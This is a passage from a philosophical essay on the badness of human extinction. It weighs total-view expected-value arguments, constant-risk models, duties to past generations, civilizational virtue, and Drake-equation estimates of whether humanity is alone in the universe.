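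Both calculations assume that values can be compared across theories, and that a benefit to an existing person is worth the same on each. Some philosophers deny that such comparisons are possible. Others would weight theories more equally, for instance by making the gap in value between the best and worst available options the same size on every theory. In the choice between the 10 million people and the cut in risk, a theory with 1% credence would then get only 1% of the weight, and the person would save the 10 million. Greaves and Ord admit that "all bets are off" when they compare theories by structure in this way.

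Even if the comparison is sound, critics can accuse the method of fanaticism, because it can make someone's decisions depend on a theory they think is almost certainly false, if the stakes are high enough according to that theory. Greaves and Ord compare this to Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, a large enough reward makes handing over the wallet the better bet. They answer that 1% is more like the odds on which people insure their homes, and that nobody who knows the state of the debate should have a credence in the total view much below 1%. But they also say it is not unreasonable to take their results as a reason to reject the method.

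None of the theories on their list includes the asymmetry. They note that the total view dominates a rival theory unless the rival's case for risking extinction keeps getting stronger as the future population grows, and they doubt that any serious theory meets this condition. The asymmetry meets it if a fixed share of future lives would be miserable. If we give the total view 1% credence and the asymmetry 99%, and a miserable life is as bad as a happy one is good, extinction comes out better for future people once more than about 1% of them would be miserable.

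The argument also relies on the total view, because all the extra weight on the future comes from the chance that this view is right. It may persuade someone who gives the view a small chance of being right, but it cannot show that the future matters this much without the total view.

### When the total view gives no overwhelming priority

The figure of 10<sup>12</sup> lives assumes that humanity will last for a very long time if it survives the present danger. Wiblin and colleagues asked Ord about a simpler model, in which the risk is constant, as in Holt's calculations, but people can reduce it only in their own century.

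Let r be the risk per century, v the value of each century that humanity survives, and W the expected value of the future. Humanity must survive this century to gain v and then faces the same prospects again, so W = (1 − r)(v + W). Solving for W gives v + W = v/r. Removing all of this century's risk raises the probability of gaining v + W from 1 − r to 1, so the gain is r(v + W) = r × v/r = v.

The result is exactly one century's value, whatever the risk. If the risk is 1% per century rather than 50%, people remove a risk 50 times smaller but save a future 50 times longer. Ord said that reducing existential risk is important on this model, "but not overwhelmingly so".

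The value of the same 0.01-point cut depends on the risk in later centuries. Suppose each century has 8.2 billion lives and the risk in every later century is s. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1/s centuries, including this one, so the cut is worth 820,000/s lives.

| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries | Value of the 0.01-point cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 6 | 4.9 million lives |
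| 1 in 100 | 100 | 82 million lives |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 8.2 billion lives |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 8.2 trillion lives |

If the risk stays at Ord's one in six each century, then on the total view reducing it is worth only six times what it is worth for people now alive. The value returns to the trillions only if later risk falls to almost nothing.

The philosopher David Thorstad uses this result against longtermists who think both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. If high risk continues, it makes the future they are saving short, even though it seems to make their work more urgent. It also makes permanently halving the risk less valuable, as Holt's sums imply. Thorstad argues that to hold both beliefs, longtermists must show that the risk will soon fall steeply and stay low, and he doubts that they have good grounds for thinking so.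 Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective* (2025), also accept the total view for the sake of argument, but they contend that smaller catastrophes may also lower the population permanently, so extinction is not unique in its long-run effects.

Ord expects the risk to fall. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the present period of danger can last only a handful of centuries, because humanity will either reduce the risk or succumb to it. This alone doesn't make success likely, since a constant risk of one in six per century would also end the period by ending humanity within a few centuries. But Ord also sees reason for hope because people can now build global institutions to manage these risks, which they could not do five centuries ago.

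A fall in risk need not be certain to matter. If there is a 1% chance that humanity becomes safe after this century and has 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, the 0.01-percentage-point cut in risk is worth at least 10<sup>10</sup> lives. But this figure drops quickly if safety comes later. If the risk is one in six per century, humanity has a 40% chance of surviving five more dangerous centuries, a 2.6% chance of surviving twenty and about a 0.01% chance of surviving fifty.

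## The past, humanity's character and its place in the universe

If everyone freely stopped having children and the last generation died in comfort, Ord's appeals to the present and to the quality of future lives would give no reason to object, but his other three grounds might. Those three might also explain why killing the last 1% of people would be worse than killing the other 99%. If a war killed 99% of people, the survivors could still look after what earlier people left them and keep intelligence going in what may be an otherwise empty universe.

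### What the living owe the dead

Ord draws on the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke's idea that society is a partnership between generations. He told the Future of Life Institute that even a crude iron shovel would be forever out of reach without what earlier people passed on. In his view, people alive today are trustees of this vast inheritance, and if they let it perish, they would be the first of 10,000 generations to fail to hand it on. Nobody can repay the dead directly, so each generation has to meet its obligation by benefiting later ones.

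Ord said one could understand this as a duty to the dead, or as a duty to future people that arises from what the dead did. In *A Partnership for the Ages*, Dees (2022) defends Burke's idea and similarly distinguishes backward-looking obligations to respect the legacy of the past from forward-looking obligations to leave the world a decent place.

A duty to our successors forbids leaving them a ruined world, but it may not require that we have any successors. Similarly, hikers who find firewood in a mountain hut ought to leave some for the next party, but if nobody will ever come again, they wrong no one by leaving none. A duty to the dead doesn't depend on anyone coming after us, because it is owed to people who really lived. Extinction might therefore wrong them even if it wronged nobody else.

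Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard defend a duty of this kind in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019). In their main example, Michael gives part of his liver to save Jeff, a stranger, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. Kaczmarek and Beard think Jeff has wronged Michael. More generally, when someone makes a great sacrifice beyond their duty, reasonably judging that it will let others achieve a greater good, those others wrong that person if they fail to promote that good. Many people gave up life, limb or livelihood for posterity. Extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile, so it would wrong them even if everyone alive agreed to it.

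Finneron-Burns, the contractualist who thinks extinction is wrong only because of harm to existing people, replied in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). She argues that wasting a sacrifice betrays no one's trust, because trust requires an agreement and we have none with our forebears. If someone gives their neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will start a college fund for their children, and the neighbours renovate the kitchen instead, she sees no betrayal. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours do betray the giver's trust but may have a good enough excuse. In their view, benefactors trust people to respond to the moral reasons that a sacrifice creates, and this trust needs no prior agreement.

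She also asks who would receive the benefit that extinction wastes. Jeff lost years he could have had, but people who never exist lose nothing unless existence itself can benefit them. Kaczmarek and Beard assume that it can, as they did in their earlier reply to her. Their evidence is our gratitude to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, Soviet officers who helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons. If there had been a nuclear war, many people now alive would never have existed, so they can't be better off than they would have been, yet their gratitude seems appropriate. Kaczmarek and Beard add that the duty to secure these benefits is for the sake of the dead, not the possible people.

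This makes the argument compatible with neutrality about adding people, but the strength of the duty is harder to separate from the total view. Kaczmarek and Beard hold that a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile. If every happy life it makes possible adds to its worth, the debt grows with the size of the future, and people who doubt that extra happy lives are good will also doubt that the debt grows in this way. Those doubters could instead tie the debt to what the dead hoped for, such as a free country or a cure for a disease. But Kaczmarek and Beard reject this, because they think benefactors can expect us to respect moral reasons rather than their wishes.

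Kaczmarek and Beard hold that a generation that freely chose to have no children would wrong the dead, but would not always act wrongly overall. They say that nobody can oblige others to make a greater sacrifice than their own, and that a decisive obligation to the past should broadly fit our long-term interests and our idea of a good life. Raising a child is a smaller sacrifice than dying in a war, so the first condition would excuse few people. The second could excuse many. While some people want children, nobody else needs to have any for humanity to continue. If almost nobody wanted them, the duty to the past would require people to become parents against their own idea of a good life, and it would probably not be decisive. This would not excuse a generation that died out through carelessness.

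People also made sacrifices to end slavery and eradicate smallpox, and Ord suggests in the book that we may have duties to acknowledge and repair past wrongs. These debts give us reasons to fight disease and injustice now, as well as to survive. There is some reason to put survival first, since nobody can finish the other work without it, but a small reduction in the risk of extinction doesn't necessarily honour the dead more than a large reduction in malaria.

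### Whether humanity can be reckless

Ord also treats humanity as a single agent and finds it "crazily impatient and imprudent". He told the Future of Life Institute that a typical species lasts about a million years and humanity is about 200,000 years old, so it resembles an adolescent a fifth of the way through life. People find it hard to think more than a couple of election cycles, or about eight years, ahead. Ord compares those eight years to the next eight hours of the adolescent's life, though the equivalent in an 80-year life is closer to six hours. Someone who risks all their remaining decades for an afternoon's enjoyment is foolish even if they endanger nobody else.

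Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, quotes a passage from Ord's book saying that one could give civilizational virtues "a fundamental moral significance", or simply use them to diagnose weaknesses and suggest remedies. The diagnostic use is easy to accept, but it adds no new reason for concern. If calling humanity impatient only helps explain why people neglect the future, we still need a separate reason to stop neglecting it. For virtue to be its own ground for concern, humanity must be the kind of thing that can have virtues, and risking extinction must be a vice for some reason other than the lost happiness.

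Sandberg defines a civilizational virtue as a trait that a civilization has acquired and that either leads to good results or is valuable for its own sake. Individual members need not have the trait. For instance, individual scientists are biased, but their institutions can weed out mistakes and make the community more truthful. Some philosophers hold that a group is virtuous only if its members commit themselves to a good end because it is good. They would deny that a market is virtuous when it brings prosperity that none of its traders aims at.

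Sandberg also answers the argument that nobody can praise or blame humanity for large-scale history because it follows fixed laws, as the pressure of a gas does whatever its individual molecules do. He thinks history is sometimes more like an earthquake, which can start with the slip of a single grain of crystal. Small groups have founded religions and international institutions that changed the course of events. He concludes that a civilization can in principle be virtuous, but doubts that humanity has much control over its collective actions today. Agreements such as the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, are signs that it may gain more control.

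That doubt is a problem for the adolescent analogy. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that avoiding catastrophe would not be very hard in a "single player game". But if one country holds off from a dangerous technology, others may get ahead. Two countries that each build a weapon for fear of the other may both be acting prudently, and neither has an adolescent's weakness of will. In that case humanity's imprudence is a failure of coordination, and calling it a vice doesn't show that anyone has one. The appeal to virtue can still apply to individuals. Sandberg lists gratitude to past generations and fairness to future ones among the individual virtues that can motivate people to protect the future, and a leader who gambles with everyone's survival is reckless whether or not humanity is an agent.

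Another objection is that calling extinction imprudent assumes that survival is good. An adolescent has reason to be careful because the same person would enjoy the later years. Humanity's later years would belong to other people, who would not miss them if they never existed. Sandberg accepts that, at least on an Aristotelian view, a civilization needs a *telos*, an ultimate good to strive for. He suggests that this could be the total wellbeing of its inhabitants, but then the appeal to virtue would rest on the same sum that Ord's critics reject. He also says that self-preservation makes sense as a virtue because all other virtues require a civilization to exist. But all vices require this too, and a brave person sometimes gives up their life for something better.

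The best reply is that recklessness depends on how people make a decision as well as on what they lose. A trustee who gambles a client's savings at a casino is reckless, whatever the client planned to do with the money. People disagree about how good the future will be, and many have hardly thought about it. Running a large, avoidable risk of extinction before they have thought about it properly is similarly reckless, because nobody can reverse extinction. This argument requires only that the future might be valuable, for any of several reasons, not that a larger sum of happiness is better. It doesn't condemn a painless extinction that everyone chose after long and careful thought.

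The argument from humanity's character also doesn't settle how much people should sacrifice. Sandberg notes that a patient civilization may leave its living members worse off, for instance by saving fossil fuels for later generations. Compassion is a virtue too, and a prudent civilization that neglected its poor to be safe would lack it.

### The chance that humanity is alone

The remaining ground is that Earth may be the only place in the universe with life, or at least with intelligent life, in which case our extinction would destroy something found nowhere else. Before he wrote the book, Ord worked on this possibility in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), a paper on why a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of other civilizations. Scientists often estimate the number of detectable civilizations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors,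 including the rate at which stars form, the share of habitable planets where life begins and how long civilizations last. They usually enter a single best guess for each factor.

A toy example in the paper shows how this misleads. Suppose the chance that a civilization arises around a star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If each factor is set at 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations, with practically no chance of having none. But if each factor is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several factors may be low at once.

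The real uncertainty is far wider, especially about how often life begins. Using their own judgement of the evidence, Sandberg and colleagues found an average of 27 million civilizations per galaxy, but a median of 0.32 and a 52% chance that we are alone in ours. They then took into account that nobody has detected another civilization. Failing to find signals from a thousand stars changes the estimate little, but the lack of any alien settlement in our part of the galaxy changes it a lot, provided that other civilizations would spread and that we would recognise them.

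*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (March 2026) gives much lower odds that we are alone in the observable universe. It treats humanity as a single data point and cautiously estimates an average of one civilization per observable universe. With that average, the chance of at least one civilization is 63% and the chance of at least two is 26%, so given that we exist, the chance that another civilization does too is 26/63, or about 42%. Applying a lower limit to a wide range of possible numbers raises that chance further.

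| Estimate | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and colleagues, ignoring the silence | 52% | 38% |
| With no signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| With no sign of settlement | 99.6% | 85% |
| *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, before the limit | 48% | 26% |
| After the limit | 32% | 2.4% |

Using humanity as a data point is open to challenge, because anyone who asks the question will find at least one civilization, however rare civilizations are. The higher settlement figures are also open to doubt. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, model the chance that we would have received a signal since the Space Age began, and find that we should expect silence if Earth's evolutionary timeline is typical.

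Biologists disagree about how rare intelligence is even where life exists. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of 10 billion years. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter inferred that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and is therefore rare, because evolution must pass through one or more very improbable "hard steps". Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may be no hard steps. In their account, complex cells, animals and humans appeared late because Earth's surface could not support them earlier. They do not claim to have refuted Carter. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) still examines the genetic code and symbolic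 language as possible bottlenecks.

If Mills and colleagues are right only about what happened after life began, the 2018 estimates change little. When Sandberg and colleagues set every factor except the origin of life to the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance that we are alone was still 41% for the galaxy and 32% for the observable universe. That chance would fall much further if life also begins easily.

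### Whether rarity makes extinction worse

Whether we are alone in the universe matters here only if it affects the importance of what extinction would destroy. Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, distinguishes a thing's value in itself from its significance, or how much attention it deserves when we consider everything there is. A person's pain is just as bad in a crowded universe as in an empty one. But if there is no other life, life on Earth is the only thing that matters anywhere, and humans have a special place within it because of what their intelligence makes possible. Kahane adds that rarity can increase a thing's value, as it does for the remains of an antique statue when few like it exist. In *Anybody Out There?* (2016), he says that if intelligent life is common, our extinction would be no more than "a sad footnote" on the cosmic scale.

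Rarity does not make something valuable by itself. The cracks in a dried puddle may form a unique pattern, but nobody needs to preserve it. Kahane can accept this, because he claims only that rarity adds to value that is already there. A more serious difficulty is that extinction would leave nobody to miss us, whereas the breaking of the last statue of its kind leaves people who can no longer see one. A defender of this ground must therefore say that a universe with intelligent life is better than an empty one even if it is not better for anyone. Strict person-affecting views rule out this claim about impersonal value.

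The argument from humanity's place in the universe isn't a claim about the sum of wellbeing. Suppose there are a thousand other civilizations, each as large and happy as ours. On the total view, our extinction would be equally bad with or without them, because the same 10<sup>16</sup> future lives would be lost. If rarity matters, our extinction would be much worse without them. And if we are alone, a secure population of ten million could keep intelligence going as well as ten billion could, so someone who accepts this argument can still be neutral about adding the other people.

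Other philosophers also look for impersonal value that isn't a sum of happiness. Johann Frick, whom Kaczmarek and Beard quote, thinks humanity as a whole is valuable for its own sake, and that this value doesn't depend only on how long humanity lasts. If each generation vanished without a trace before the next appeared, our species would survive but lose its history, its traditions and the bond between parents and children. Owen Clifton asks whether the value of rational activity explains why extinction is bad. In an abstract published by Queen's University, he objects that a dystopia could contain more net happiness than a utopia, so total happiness can't explain why losing the utopia would be so much worse.

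We will probably never prove that we are alone, as one reader objected in the comments on Kahane's 2016 post. But a fair chance of being alone still gives us a reason to protect humanity, just as a fair chance that a painting is the last of its kind is a reason not to burn it. The size of the chance matters, because the expected loss from destroying the only intelligence in the observable universe is about a sixteenth as large at 2.4% as at 38%. Another commenter asked whether aliens too far away ever to affect us can make us less important. If only aliens within reach count, we are more likely to be alone in the relevant sense.

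On this ground, some existential catastrophes are also less serious than Ord takes them to be. If humanity died out but other animals survived, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, which is more likely if there are no hard steps. That would restore intelligence to the universe, but Ord told the Future of Life Institute that he would not count such a species as fulfilling humanity's potential. An AI that replaced us might also preserve intelligence. Ord would accept artificial successors if they could realise one of the best futures open to us, but not if their existence had very little value. A permanent dystopia would preserve intelligence too, but that wouldn't make it good. In Kahane's view, if we are alone and create hell on Earth, we make the universe itself bad.
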